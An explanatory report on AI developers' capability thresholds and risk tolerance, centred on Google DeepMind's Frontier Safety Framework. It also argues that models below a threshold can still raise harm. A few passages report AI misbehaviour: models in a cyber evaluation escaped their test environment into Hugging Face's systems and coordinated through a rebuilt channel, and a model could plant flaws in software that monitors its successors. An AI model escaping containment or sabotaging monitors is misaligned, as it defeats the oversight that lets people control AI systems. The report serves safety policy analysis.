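# Risk below the critical capability level, and how AI developers can justify their risk thresholds

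## What is a critical capability level, and what does it decide?

A critical capability level (CCL) is Google DeepMind's term for a level of ability at which an AI model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company, which develops Gemini, tests its models for abilities such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyber attack, and compares the results with a short list of CCLs. If a model has reached a CCL, the company must add safeguards and argue in writing that they are sufficient before releasing it. It can generally release other models without that argument.

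These rules are part of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Several other AI developers also publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them.

### Why developers tied safeguards to capabilities

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, according to its own report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year. Google DeepMind released its framework in May 2024, becoming the third frontier company to publish such a policy, according to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In the same month, sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish similar policies, and four more joined later.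 By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds.

These companies worried mostly about models that nobody had built yet. In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind aimed to have its procedures running by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the risks materialised. Strong safeguards can also slow research and restrict access to useful tools. By tying safeguards to capabilities, a developer could keep ordinary precautions for its existing models and commit in advance to stronger ones for later models.

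Under the resulting rule, if a model can do X, the developer will do Y. One of the 2024 CCLs described a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. If a model gained that ability, Google DeepMind would protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards. It would also limit what users could get from the model. If a model passed the warning tests before those protections were ready, Google DeepMind would pause deployment or development, or add other measures such as more precise tests.

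In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic called the two halves of the rule Capability Thresholds and Required Safeguards. The policy has since reached version 3.4. In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR reviewed, "High" thresholds call for safeguards before deployment, and "Critical" thresholds also call for them during development.

### Thresholds, harm and risk

A critical capability level (CCL) is a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer requires extra safeguards. One such threshold would be a model's ability to guide an untrained person through making a known biological agent.

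A risk threshold is a limit on risk itself, stated as the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. For example, a developer might accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills more than a thousand people. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains no such figure.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. For example, a rule might require developers to test any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so it works better for deciding when to test a model than for deciding whether it is safe. Google DeepMind used it in roughly this way in 2024, when it aimed to re-test its models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines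 model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power.

Google DeepMind does not define severe harm, the outcome that the CCLs exist to prevent. The company has to use its judgement for the many cases between a stolen password, which would not count, and an engineered pandemic, which plainly would.

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of carrying out a harmful act that comes from using the model. If one amateur in a hundred could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, and three in a hundred could do so with the model's help, the uplift is two percentage points. The size of the uplift depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Google DeepMind measures uplift for its misuse CCLs against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI measures it for its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. A fixed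 baseline keeps each new model from looking harmless merely because the previous one was nearly as capable.

Risk can also be described as inherent, residual or marginal. Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards, and residual risk is what remains with them in place. If a model without safeguards would lead to a certain kind of attack with a likelihood of 30 in a million per year, and refusals and account bans stop nine attempts in ten, the residual risk is 3 in a million per year. Marginal risk is what a release adds to the risk that already exists, given other models and tools. If a rival's unprotected model already offers the same attackers the same help, the marginal risk of the new release may be close to zero, although its inherent risk is still 30 in a million.

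### The current levels

Version 3.1 of the framework, dated 17 April 2026, is the newest that Google DeepMind lists. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counted four editions in 23 months and found no later one as of 23 September. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, still includes a CCL assessment for each risk area.

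To set a CCL, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum set of abilities a model would need for them. The current list has five CCLs, each with a recommended level of security for the model's weights. The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, in which higher numbers mean protection against stronger attackers. Google DeepMind added a level called "2+", which is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups.

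| Domain | CCL | What a model at this level does | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Uplift level 1 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | Uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact cyber attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Level 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
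| Machine learning research and development | Acceleration level 1 | Has already sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| Machine learning research and development | Automation level 1 | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | 4 |

The two research levels exist because a model that speeds up AI development could leave society less able to manage every other AI risk. In the October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the research were becoming automated.

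The list has changed a lot since 2024. The original had seven levels, including one for a model that could rent hardware and run copies of itself, and one for a model that could help a PhD-level expert develop novel biological threats. Neither is a separate CCL any longer. The original acceleration level gave a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress as an example, but the current one uses only the word "substantially".

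The misuse levels have also moved from describing what a model can do towards describing what would happen if people used it. In 2024, one cyber CCL was the ability to enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. Its successor depends on additional expected harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the company now assesses expected real-world harm more directly, where it had earlier looked mainly at capability in isolation. This brings a CCL closer to a risk threshold, though it still doesn't put a number on the risk. It also makes the level harder to test for, because an evaluation can show that a model solves a given hacking problem, but someone still has to estimate how many attackers would benefit and how much damage they would do.

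### One model through the process

Imagine that Google DeepMind has trained a new model, Larch, which is more capable than anything it has released.

Risk identification starts before Larch exists. Google DeepMind decides which harms its models could plausibly contribute to and develops scenarios for each. For the cyber domain, according to the Gemini 3 Pro report, staff studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years. They divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. One or two specialists per case then estimated what each phase had cost, and the team estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. For machine learning research, the company set its CCLs by overall judgement instead, because the scenarios were too novel and abstract for such a calculation.

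Larch then goes through an inherent risk assessment, which Google DeepMind normally completes before it first releases a new model outside the company. The main part is a set of early warning evaluations, which test the specific abilities that matter for a CCL. In CBRN, these include multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and exercises in which experts try to get help from Larch that they couldn't find on the web. In cyber, Larch attempts hard security challenges. Testers also give Larch tools and extra computation to try to bring out its full ability, since users will build systems around the model that provide both.

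Google DeepMind first compares the results with an alert threshold, which it sets somewhat below the CCL. This gap, the safety buffer, allows for progress between rounds of testing. According to the model card for *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round will not reach the CCL either. In the first version of the framework, the buffer was large enough that tests should catch a model before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL. Version 3.1 has no fixed figure, and Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up.

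Suppose Larch stays below every alert threshold except the one for cyber. Google DeepMind then studies how close Larch is to the cyber CCL, with outside experts if it needs them, and draws up a response plan, which will usually consist of safeguards. If Larch is far from the CCL and its risks still look acceptable, the company may reset the alert threshold instead.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold but had not reached the CCL. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set, but did not solve any of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Three months later, Google DeepMind reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro, although its cyber abilities were stronger than Gemini 3 Pro's.

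The company uses all of this evidence to judge whether a model has reached the CCL itself, and it leaves a margin for the limits of its tests and scenarios. Under the procedure in the Gemini 3 Pro report, if the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it records that doubt and applies mitigations accordingly.

If Google DeepMind finds that Larch has reached the cyber CCL, it moves to mitigation, which covers both the security of the weights and the safeguards around use, such as training Larch to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do and verifying who they are. It then assesses the residual risk, and may consider how well the safeguards hold up under attack, how widely it plans to release the model, what other public models already offer and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse. Marginal risk therefore becomes relevant at this stage, after the company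 has used a baseline without generative AI to decide whether Larch reached the level.

Because Larch has reached a CCL, the assessment must also include a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body then accepts or rejects the residual risk. Google DeepMind acknowledges that these assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". For misuse CCLs, the company needs the body's approval only for external release, so staff could keep using and developing Larch in the meantime. For the machine learning research CCLs, it also needs approval for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research.

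If Google DeepMind instead finds that Larch has reached no CCL and none of the lower "tracked" levels it added in April 2026, the process ends with the inherent risk assessment. The company treats Larch as acceptable for further development and deployment. It does not have to assess residual risk or write a safety case, and the governance body has no residual risk to approve. Under the previous version of the framework, for example, Google DeepMind ran its full set of early warning evaluations on Gemini 3 Pro, found that the model had reached no CCL, and deemed it acceptable to deploy.

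Larch would probably still have safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some mitigations before models reach a CCL and as part of its standard development, and it kept protections for Gemini 3 Pro in the cyber and CBRN domains. But the framework does not require the company to show that a model below the CCLs has adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind would repeat the full assessment for an improved version of Larch only if that version were materially more capable and the company believed the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

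## What do frameworks say about models below the level, and what do they leave unjustified?

In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind defines a critical capability level as one at which a model without mitigations "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". It also states that a model which reaches none of its levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". This rule applies even to a model that falls slightly short of a level, although the definition only describes models at the level.

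The rule doesn't follow from the definition. If a doctor says that people over 65 may face a heightened risk from flu, a 64-year-old or a 30-year-old with asthma may still be at considerable risk. The doctor has picked out one group that needs attention without making any claim about everyone else.

"Heightened" risk is higher than some baseline, but risk is "acceptable" only if it falls below a limit that someone has chosen. Suppose a model at the cyber CCL would, without safeguards, add 30 in a million to the yearly chance of a severe attack, and a model just below the CCL would add 25 in a million. Both models are too risky if the developer will accept only 10 in a million, and both are acceptable if it will accept 50 in a million. The CCL is the right dividing line only if the limit lies between 25 and 30 in a million, and Google DeepMind has not stated a limit.

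### The argument behind the rule

Google DeepMind does give a reason for its rule. A model below every level, it writes, "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to the harms in question. This relies on each CCL being, as the company intends, the "minimal set of capabilities" needed for severe harm. For Larch, the imaginary new model, the full argument would be:

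1. Google DeepMind has identified the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm.
2. For each path, it has worked out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need, and has made that set a CCL.
3. Its tests show that Larch does not have any of these sets.
4. Larch therefore cannot contribute substantially to severe harm.
5. Larch's risk is therefore acceptable.

Even if the tests in step 3 are perfect, the argument works only if several other things are true.

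One assumption is that the company has found every path that matters. In 2024, Google DeepMind had a CCL for biological weapons but none for chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, although it was already testing for these and listed them as candidates for inclusion. It added a CCL for harmful manipulation only in September 2025. If the current rule had applied that summer, a model that could talk large numbers of people into dangerous acts could have counted as acceptable, because no CCL covered manipulation. Google DeepMind says that it keeps looking for new risk domains, and by writing "main foreseeable paths" it acknowledges that the list may be incomplete. But the acceptance rule makes no exception for paths that the company has missed.

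The capabilities in a CCL must also be necessary for the harm. A set of capabilities can be minimal, meaning that removing any one would make it insufficient, without being the only set that works. For example, an attacker might get into a power company's network through an undiscovered software flaw, or by tricking an employee into giving up a password. If a CCL described only models that can find undiscovered flaws, a model that writes very persuasive emails but can't find such flaws would be below it, yet could still help the attacker cause a blackout. The attacker may also have some of the necessary skills already, or get them from another tool.

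It's also unclear whether ability is all-or-nothing. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind placed one cyber CCL at the point where a model cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, for example from $1 million to $100,000. A model that cut the cost to $125,000 would be below the CCL, although almost as many groups could then afford the attack. Some abilities may be close to all-or-nothing for some users, because a model that can complete nine of the ten stages of an attack is of little use to someone who can't do the tenth, though it would greatly help someone who can.

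The current misuse CCLs avoid part of this problem because they refer to harm directly. A model reaches the cyber CCL if it gives enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale", where expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If any increase in the chance of a severe attack counts, a model that raised the chance by one in a billion would reach the CCL, and very few useful models would be below it. If the expected harm must itself be severe, say an average of 1,000 deaths a year, a model that added an average of 900 deaths a year would be below the CCL. Google DeepMind needs a cut-off between these extremes, and it has not published one.

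The argument also leaves out smaller harms. A model might be no use for attacking a national power grid but very useful for extorting money from small clinics, and a thousand such attacks could do more damage than one severe attack. Version 3.1 partly addresses this with tracked capability levels (TCLs), which are thresholds for significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind has set TCLs for CBRN weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for cyber attacks or manipulation. A model that makes significant cyber attacks more likely, but not severe ones, therefore reaches no level, and Google DeepMind would deem it acceptable.

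Even if all of this were in order, someone would still have to decide that whatever Larch does contribute is acceptable. Google DeepMind writes in its glossary that the capability levels determine the acceptable levels of residual risk. This is circular, because a reader who asks how much risk the company accepts has to look at the CCLs, which describe abilities and "severe" harm without specifying how much risk is too much.

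### How the wording changed

| Version | What a model at a CCL may pose | A model that reaches no CCL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | "Heightened risk" | No general rule |
| 2.0, February 2025 | "Heightened risk of severe harm" | No general rule, but a proposed safety case for one kind of risk |
| 3.0, September 2025 | "Heightened risk of severe harm" | "Acceptable level of severe risk" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Heightened risk of severe harm" | "Acceptable level of risk", if it reaches no TCL either |

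The acceptance rule first appeared in version 3.0, sixteen months after Google DeepMind published the original framework. Until then, the company had mainly described what it would do when a model approached or reached a CCL, and had left the status of other models open.

In version 1.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind listed increasingly strict sets of deployment safeguards. The lowest was the "status quo" of safety training and filters against general misuse. One of the stricter sets was meant to keep the number of incidents "below a prespecified amount", which is the closest any version has come to a risk threshold. That set applied to models with critical capabilities, though, and Google DeepMind removed it in version 2.0.

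Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework did contain an early form of the argument for models below a CCL. It concerned deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Google DeepMind proposed that developers write a safety case for this risk, and suggested one based on the claim that a model below the CCL "would be incapable of substantially undermining human control". The developer would have had to support this claim with argument and evidence. Under the rule in version 3.0, a developer needs only to find that the model has reached no CCL. Misalignment, the domain in which the company had first made the argument, was the only one that the new rule didn't cover, because Google DeepMind considered its misalignment levels exploratory and attached no acceptance criteria to them.

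Version 2.0 also offered the best defence of such a rule. Google DeepMind wrote there that it had selected its CCLs "to be conservative", and that it was unclear to what extent reaching one would translate into real-world harm. If a CCL lies well below the point at which risk becomes unacceptable, models beneath it are acceptable even if risk rises gradually. Similarly, where the speed limit outside a school is 20 miles per hour, driving at 19 is nearly as dangerous as driving at 20, but both are slow enough. The company removed the note in version 3.0, in which it also introduced the acceptance rule and redefined its misuse CCLs in terms of expected severe harm. The CCLs may still be conservative, but the company no longer states this in the framework.

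The company has occasionally given a more specific reason. When it dropped its CCL for models that could rent hardware and run copies of themselves, it explained in a footnote to version 2.0 that its analysis of misuse had found no need for heightened deployment safeguards against this ability. The footnote is short and contains no figures, but it is about a particular ability and kind of harm.

The latest change is small. Version 3.1 describes a model that reaches no CCL as posing an acceptable level of "risk", whereas version 3.0 used the phrase "severe risk". The newer wording is a broader claim because it no longer limits the judgement to severe harm.

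### What other developers do

Anthropic has moved away from a rule like Google DeepMind's. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research organisation GovAI, says the company's first policy set capability levels and the safeguards required to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds, so a model just short of a threshold would not have qualified. A model that qualified still needed a standard set of protections called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2).

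Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover all publicly deployed models, whether or not they have crossed a threshold. For each kind of threat, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models already pose much of the same risk.

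Under its policy, Anthropic gives an explanation for a sub-threshold model, meaning one that its developer has judged not to have reached a given capability threshold. The explanation may still be weak, because Anthropic sets no numerical limit on the risk it will accept, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

OpenAI's approach is closer to Google DeepMind's. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the current version, describes reports that assess whether a model "has crossed a threshold that poses risks". That phrase suggests that risk begins at the threshold.

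*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* disputes this for cyber attacks, because the High threshold requires a model to automate attacks, while AI might greatly boost human attackers before it can automate anything. It also considers misuse relatively low-stakes when a company keeps control of its model, because small-scale misuse would probably happen first and the company could then withdraw the model. This argument justifies accepting some risk below a threshold better than the threshold itself does. The argument is weaker for harms that arrive without small-scale warning, or for models whose weights anyone can download.

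OpenAI's position has been shifting. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework after a model called Astra came near the Critical cyber threshold. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. This requirement would apply even to models below every threshold.

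Meta starts from outcomes instead of abilities. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the company lists catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud, and then asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that leads to one. A model that could carry out the whole scenario can therefore stay below Meta's highest threshold if another model could carry it out too. If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would uniquely enable the scenario. Meta aims to reduce risk to "moderate levels" but doesn't define moderate.

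xAI, the developer of the Grok models, puts a figure on severity. According to Stelling and colleagues, its 2025 framework is concerned with misuse that causes more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. It doesn't say how likely such an event would have to be before xAI considered a model too risky, and it sets no comparable limit for loss of control over AI. An earlier draft had specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which it had released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber attacks.

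### The December 2025 grading

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover four areas of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The team took the criteria from an earlier proposal by one of its members, Siméon Campos, and others, which adapted risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

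Each criterion received a score from 0% to 100%. A score of 10% meant the developer had barely acknowledged the matter, and 50% meant it had addressed the matter moderately but with important gaps. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two more checked the results for consistency.

One group of criteria concerned risk tolerance, the maximum risk a developer is willing to accept. The graders looked for a clear statement of this tolerance for each domain, which could describe a scenario. They also looked for a tolerance that combined severity with probability, and for an explanation of how the developer chose it.

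| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Defining a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | Below 10% |

Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and none expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI quantified severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind scored 10% for its description of the risk it would tolerate, because it referred to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

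Google DeepMind got the highest score, 50%, on a related criterion, which asked whether a developer had shown that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk below its tolerance. The graders gave it credit for explaining why models at each CCL need a certain level of security, for example because a thief could use a stolen model to build more powerful ones. That reasoning is about models that have reached a CCL, so it doesn't help to show that the risk from models below that level is acceptable.

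The grading has limits. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. The team assessed only published frameworks, so a company with careful internal analysis could score badly. The graders checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good, so a developer could get credit for a clear threshold set far too high. They also assessed version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's, both since replaced. A low score for risk tolerance means that an outsider can't tell from the framework how much risk the company has decided to accept, but it isn't evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

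### The developers' reply

Developers answer that the science is young and that they cannot avoid using judgement. Google DeepMind says this is why its assessments will often be partly subjective, and adds that mitigations should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. It asks for strong arguments instead, but concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

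The grading gives this reply some support. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer that adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. They suggest that developers could borrow good governance from older industries, but that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. It would be unreasonable to demand a precise probability that a model just below the cyber CCL will contribute to a severe attack.

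But developers can't show that a risk is acceptable while the science is this young, either. If nobody can estimate the risk from a model at a CCL, nobody can estimate it for a model just below, and calling that risk "acceptable" is a stronger claim than saying that a model at the CCL "may pose heightened risk". Cohere, a Canadian developer, left radiological, nuclear and self-replication risks out of its framework because it considered studies of them methodologically immature. Anthropic draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar uncertainty, and wants developers to make a strong case for safety.

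Google DeepMind could fill some of these gaps without better science. It could put figures on the harms it considers severe, as OpenAI and xAI have, since that is a choice about what to prevent and not a scientific finding. It could also write down its judgement about models below the CCLs, as it already does for models above them. The company must produce a safety case if Larch is slightly above the cyber CCL, even if the science is immature, but the framework has only a single clause about the capabilities Larch should not possess if it is slightly below.

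The strongest practical objection to asking for more is that developers would have to write an argument for every model, including the many that are nowhere near a CCL. But those models would need only a short argument, and a developer could cover several together. Anthropic already expects to analyse similar models as a group in its Risk Reports, provided it justifies the grouping.

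## How can a model below the level still raise the risk of harm?

Even if Google DeepMind's tests correctly show that Larch, the imaginary new model, is below every CCL, releasing it could make a severe attack more likely.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected yearly harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. For example, 200 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $2 million of damage per success, give an expected harm of $20 million a year. Tests of a model's abilities mainly help to estimate the chance of success. A model that barely changes that chance can still raise the expected harm if many attackers use it, or if it encourages more people to attempt attacks.

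In principle, Google DeepMind's misuse CCLs allow for this, because they refer to expected harm. A model that added enough expected harm in any way would reach the level. In practice, the company relies heavily on tests of ability and on scenarios it has chosen in advance. OpenAI's High threshold for cyber attacks describes only what a model can do, not how many people can use it.

### Small gains in ability

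Models usually gain dangerous abilities gradually. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated company network that an AI agent must complete 32 steps to take over. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed 11 steps on average, and three months later Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16, but neither ever finished all 32. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

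Anterola and colleagues propose setting the lowest cyber threshold at the point where a model can reliably be shown to complete all the steps at least sometimes. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would both be below it. But a criminal who could do the remaining steps by hand would have much less work left with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5.

Carter Musheno makes a similar point in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Musheno compares an attacker's skills and resources to the rungs of a ladder, and the point where an attack becomes feasible to a gate the attacker has to reach. A novice starts near the bottom, while a criminal gang or a government may already have most of the rungs. A model that is useless to one attacker can therefore make an attack feasible for another.

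This is why risk can rise gradually even if each attacker either succeeds or fails. Imagine 100 groups that want to shut down a hospital's computers. Five lack one necessary skill, 15 lack two, and the rest lack more. A model that supplies one skill makes the attack possible for five groups, and a model that supplies two makes it possible for 20. If the developer set its threshold at the point where a complete beginner could succeed, both models are below it.

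### Wide access

A small amount of uplift can do as much harm as a large amount if more attackers get it. In this invented example, one model is at the threshold and the other is below it, but more attackers can use the weaker model:

| | Model at the threshold | Sub-threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers who use it | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 0.1% |
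| Chance of success with the model | 1% | 0.4% |
| Expected successes without the model | 1 | 3 |
| Expected successes with the model | 10 | 12 |
| Successes the model adds | 9 | 9 |

The weaker model gives each attacker only a third as much uplift, but reaches three times as many attackers.

The example assumes that all 3,000 attackers would have tried without the model. If 2,000 of them try only because the model makes the attack look achievable, there would have been one success without it, and the model adds 11 successes. But if the attackers already have an equally helpful tool, the model may add none.

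A weaker model can be more dangerous than a stronger one if only the stronger one has safeguards. Suppose the developer safeguards the model at the threshold, as its framework requires, and this keeps out 90% of attackers. The remaining 100 attackers achieve 0.9 additional successes between them. If the developer releases the sub-threshold model without similar safeguards, as the framework allows, that model still adds nine successes.

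The risk therefore depends on how a developer releases a model as well as on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues multiply their estimate of harm by a number for how exposed the model is. They set this number at 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers. The number is lower if the developer restricts access, and can be higher if anyone can download the weights, because users can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

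Google DeepMind considers the scale of a release only when it assesses residual risk, so it need not consider scale for a model below every critical capability level. Larch's risk would count as acceptable under the framework whether it had ten trusted testers or a billion users.

### Abilities that combine

Google DeepMind has separate CCLs for CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation, but an attacker can use abilities from several domains at once. For example, someone who wants to sabotage a water company might need to trick an employee into approving a login and then write software that interferes with the pumps.

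Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of managing each of these, and so a 1% chance of managing both. If Larch doubles each chance to 20%, the chance of managing both rises to 4%. Larch has then quadrupled the risk of a successful attack, but testers who looked at manipulation and cyber separately would have found only that each chance doubled.

Different abilities can also provide alternative routes to the same harm. For example, an attacker could enter a power company's network by exploiting a software flaw or by tricking an employee. If each method independently has a 20% chance of working, an attacker who tries both has a 36% chance of getting in.

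Some tests already cover combinations of skills. *ABC-Bench* (2026) contains tasks that require both biology and software skills, and leading models match or exceed human experts on them. In a real laboratory, one OpenAI model also wrote and ran instructions for a robot, which then assembled pieces of DNA. A test of biological knowledge alone would not have measured this ability.

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to consider dangerous biological abilities together. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing how abilities interact and how different models interact. Google DeepMind considers general abilities such as reasoning and tool use when it assesses each domain, but it has no critical capability level for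 a model that falls slightly short in several domains at once.

### Many copies

A user can run many copies of a model at the same time. If each copy independently has a 2% chance of breaking into a network, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 copies gets in.

That calculation doesn't hold if the model lacks a skill that the attack requires, because all 100 copies will fail for the same reason. It also doesn't hold if defenders notice the first few attempts and block the rest. Extra copies help an attacker most when success depends partly on luck, attempts take few resources, and failure has few consequences. These conditions often hold for finding software flaws, because an attacker can search a copy of the software in private.

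Copies of a model can also divide the work. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a system in which AI agents working together found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. They also warn that their estimates may be too low for fully autonomous attacks, because the number of attempts would then depend on what AI systems can do rather than on how many people want to attack.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber evaluation had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the agents communicated through a shared channel, which they had rebuilt after OpenAI patched an earlier weakness. The incident shows that copies can cooperate without anyone asking them to, which a test of a single copy would miss. These were frontier models, though, so it doesn't show that weaker ones could do the same.

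### Changes after release

A model's abilities can grow after its developer has assessed it, even if the model itself stays the same. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that software which lets a model plan, use tools and act on the results can make the system more capable than the bare model. The system can also provide help that the bare model's restrictions would have prevented.

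Extra computation has a similar effect. On the simulated company network, models did up to 59% better when testers gave them ten times as much text to work with, and Anterola and colleagues report no sign that the gains were levelling off. An attacker who uses more computation than the testers did may therefore get further. If the weights are public, the attacker can also train the model on new material.

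Google DeepMind's testers give models tools and extra computation for this reason, but they can't test tools that don't exist yet. A new tool from an outside developer doesn't automatically trigger another full assessment. The company considers later improvements in capability when it assesses residual risk, but only for models that have reached a critical capability level.

A model can also weaken the defences that its successor will face. Suppose Google's engineers let Larch write the software that monitors future models, and gradually stop checking its work. Even if Larch isn't capable of severe harm itself, it might introduce a flaw that does no harm until a more capable model exploits it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes this path to harm.

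### Many small harms

The FBI received 859,532 complaints about internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, an average of about $19,000 per complaint. If AI models made this kind of crime 1% more productive, reported losses would rise by about $166 million a year, even if no single incident came close to being severe.

Anterola and colleagues estimated that giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of cyber harm a year. They attributed 73% of this to attacks that require little skill, such as phishing, email fraud and common malware. Mythos Preview is well above the threshold they propose, but weaker models can also help with many of these crimes.

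Their figures are only illustrative. They chose how to divide the world's cybercrime losses among types of attack, so the 73% depends partly on their assumptions. They also left out the ways AI helps defenders, which may matter most for common crimes such as phishing. If AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from low-skill attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

Raman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harms that involve no attacker. They expect much of the risk from AI to come from the combined effect of systems in important areas of life, for example if many employers use a model that discriminates against the same group of applicants.

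A developer can reasonably use its safety framework to prevent catastrophes and other policies to address fraud and discrimination, but this division doesn't support a general claim that the model's risk is acceptable.

### Recorded misuse

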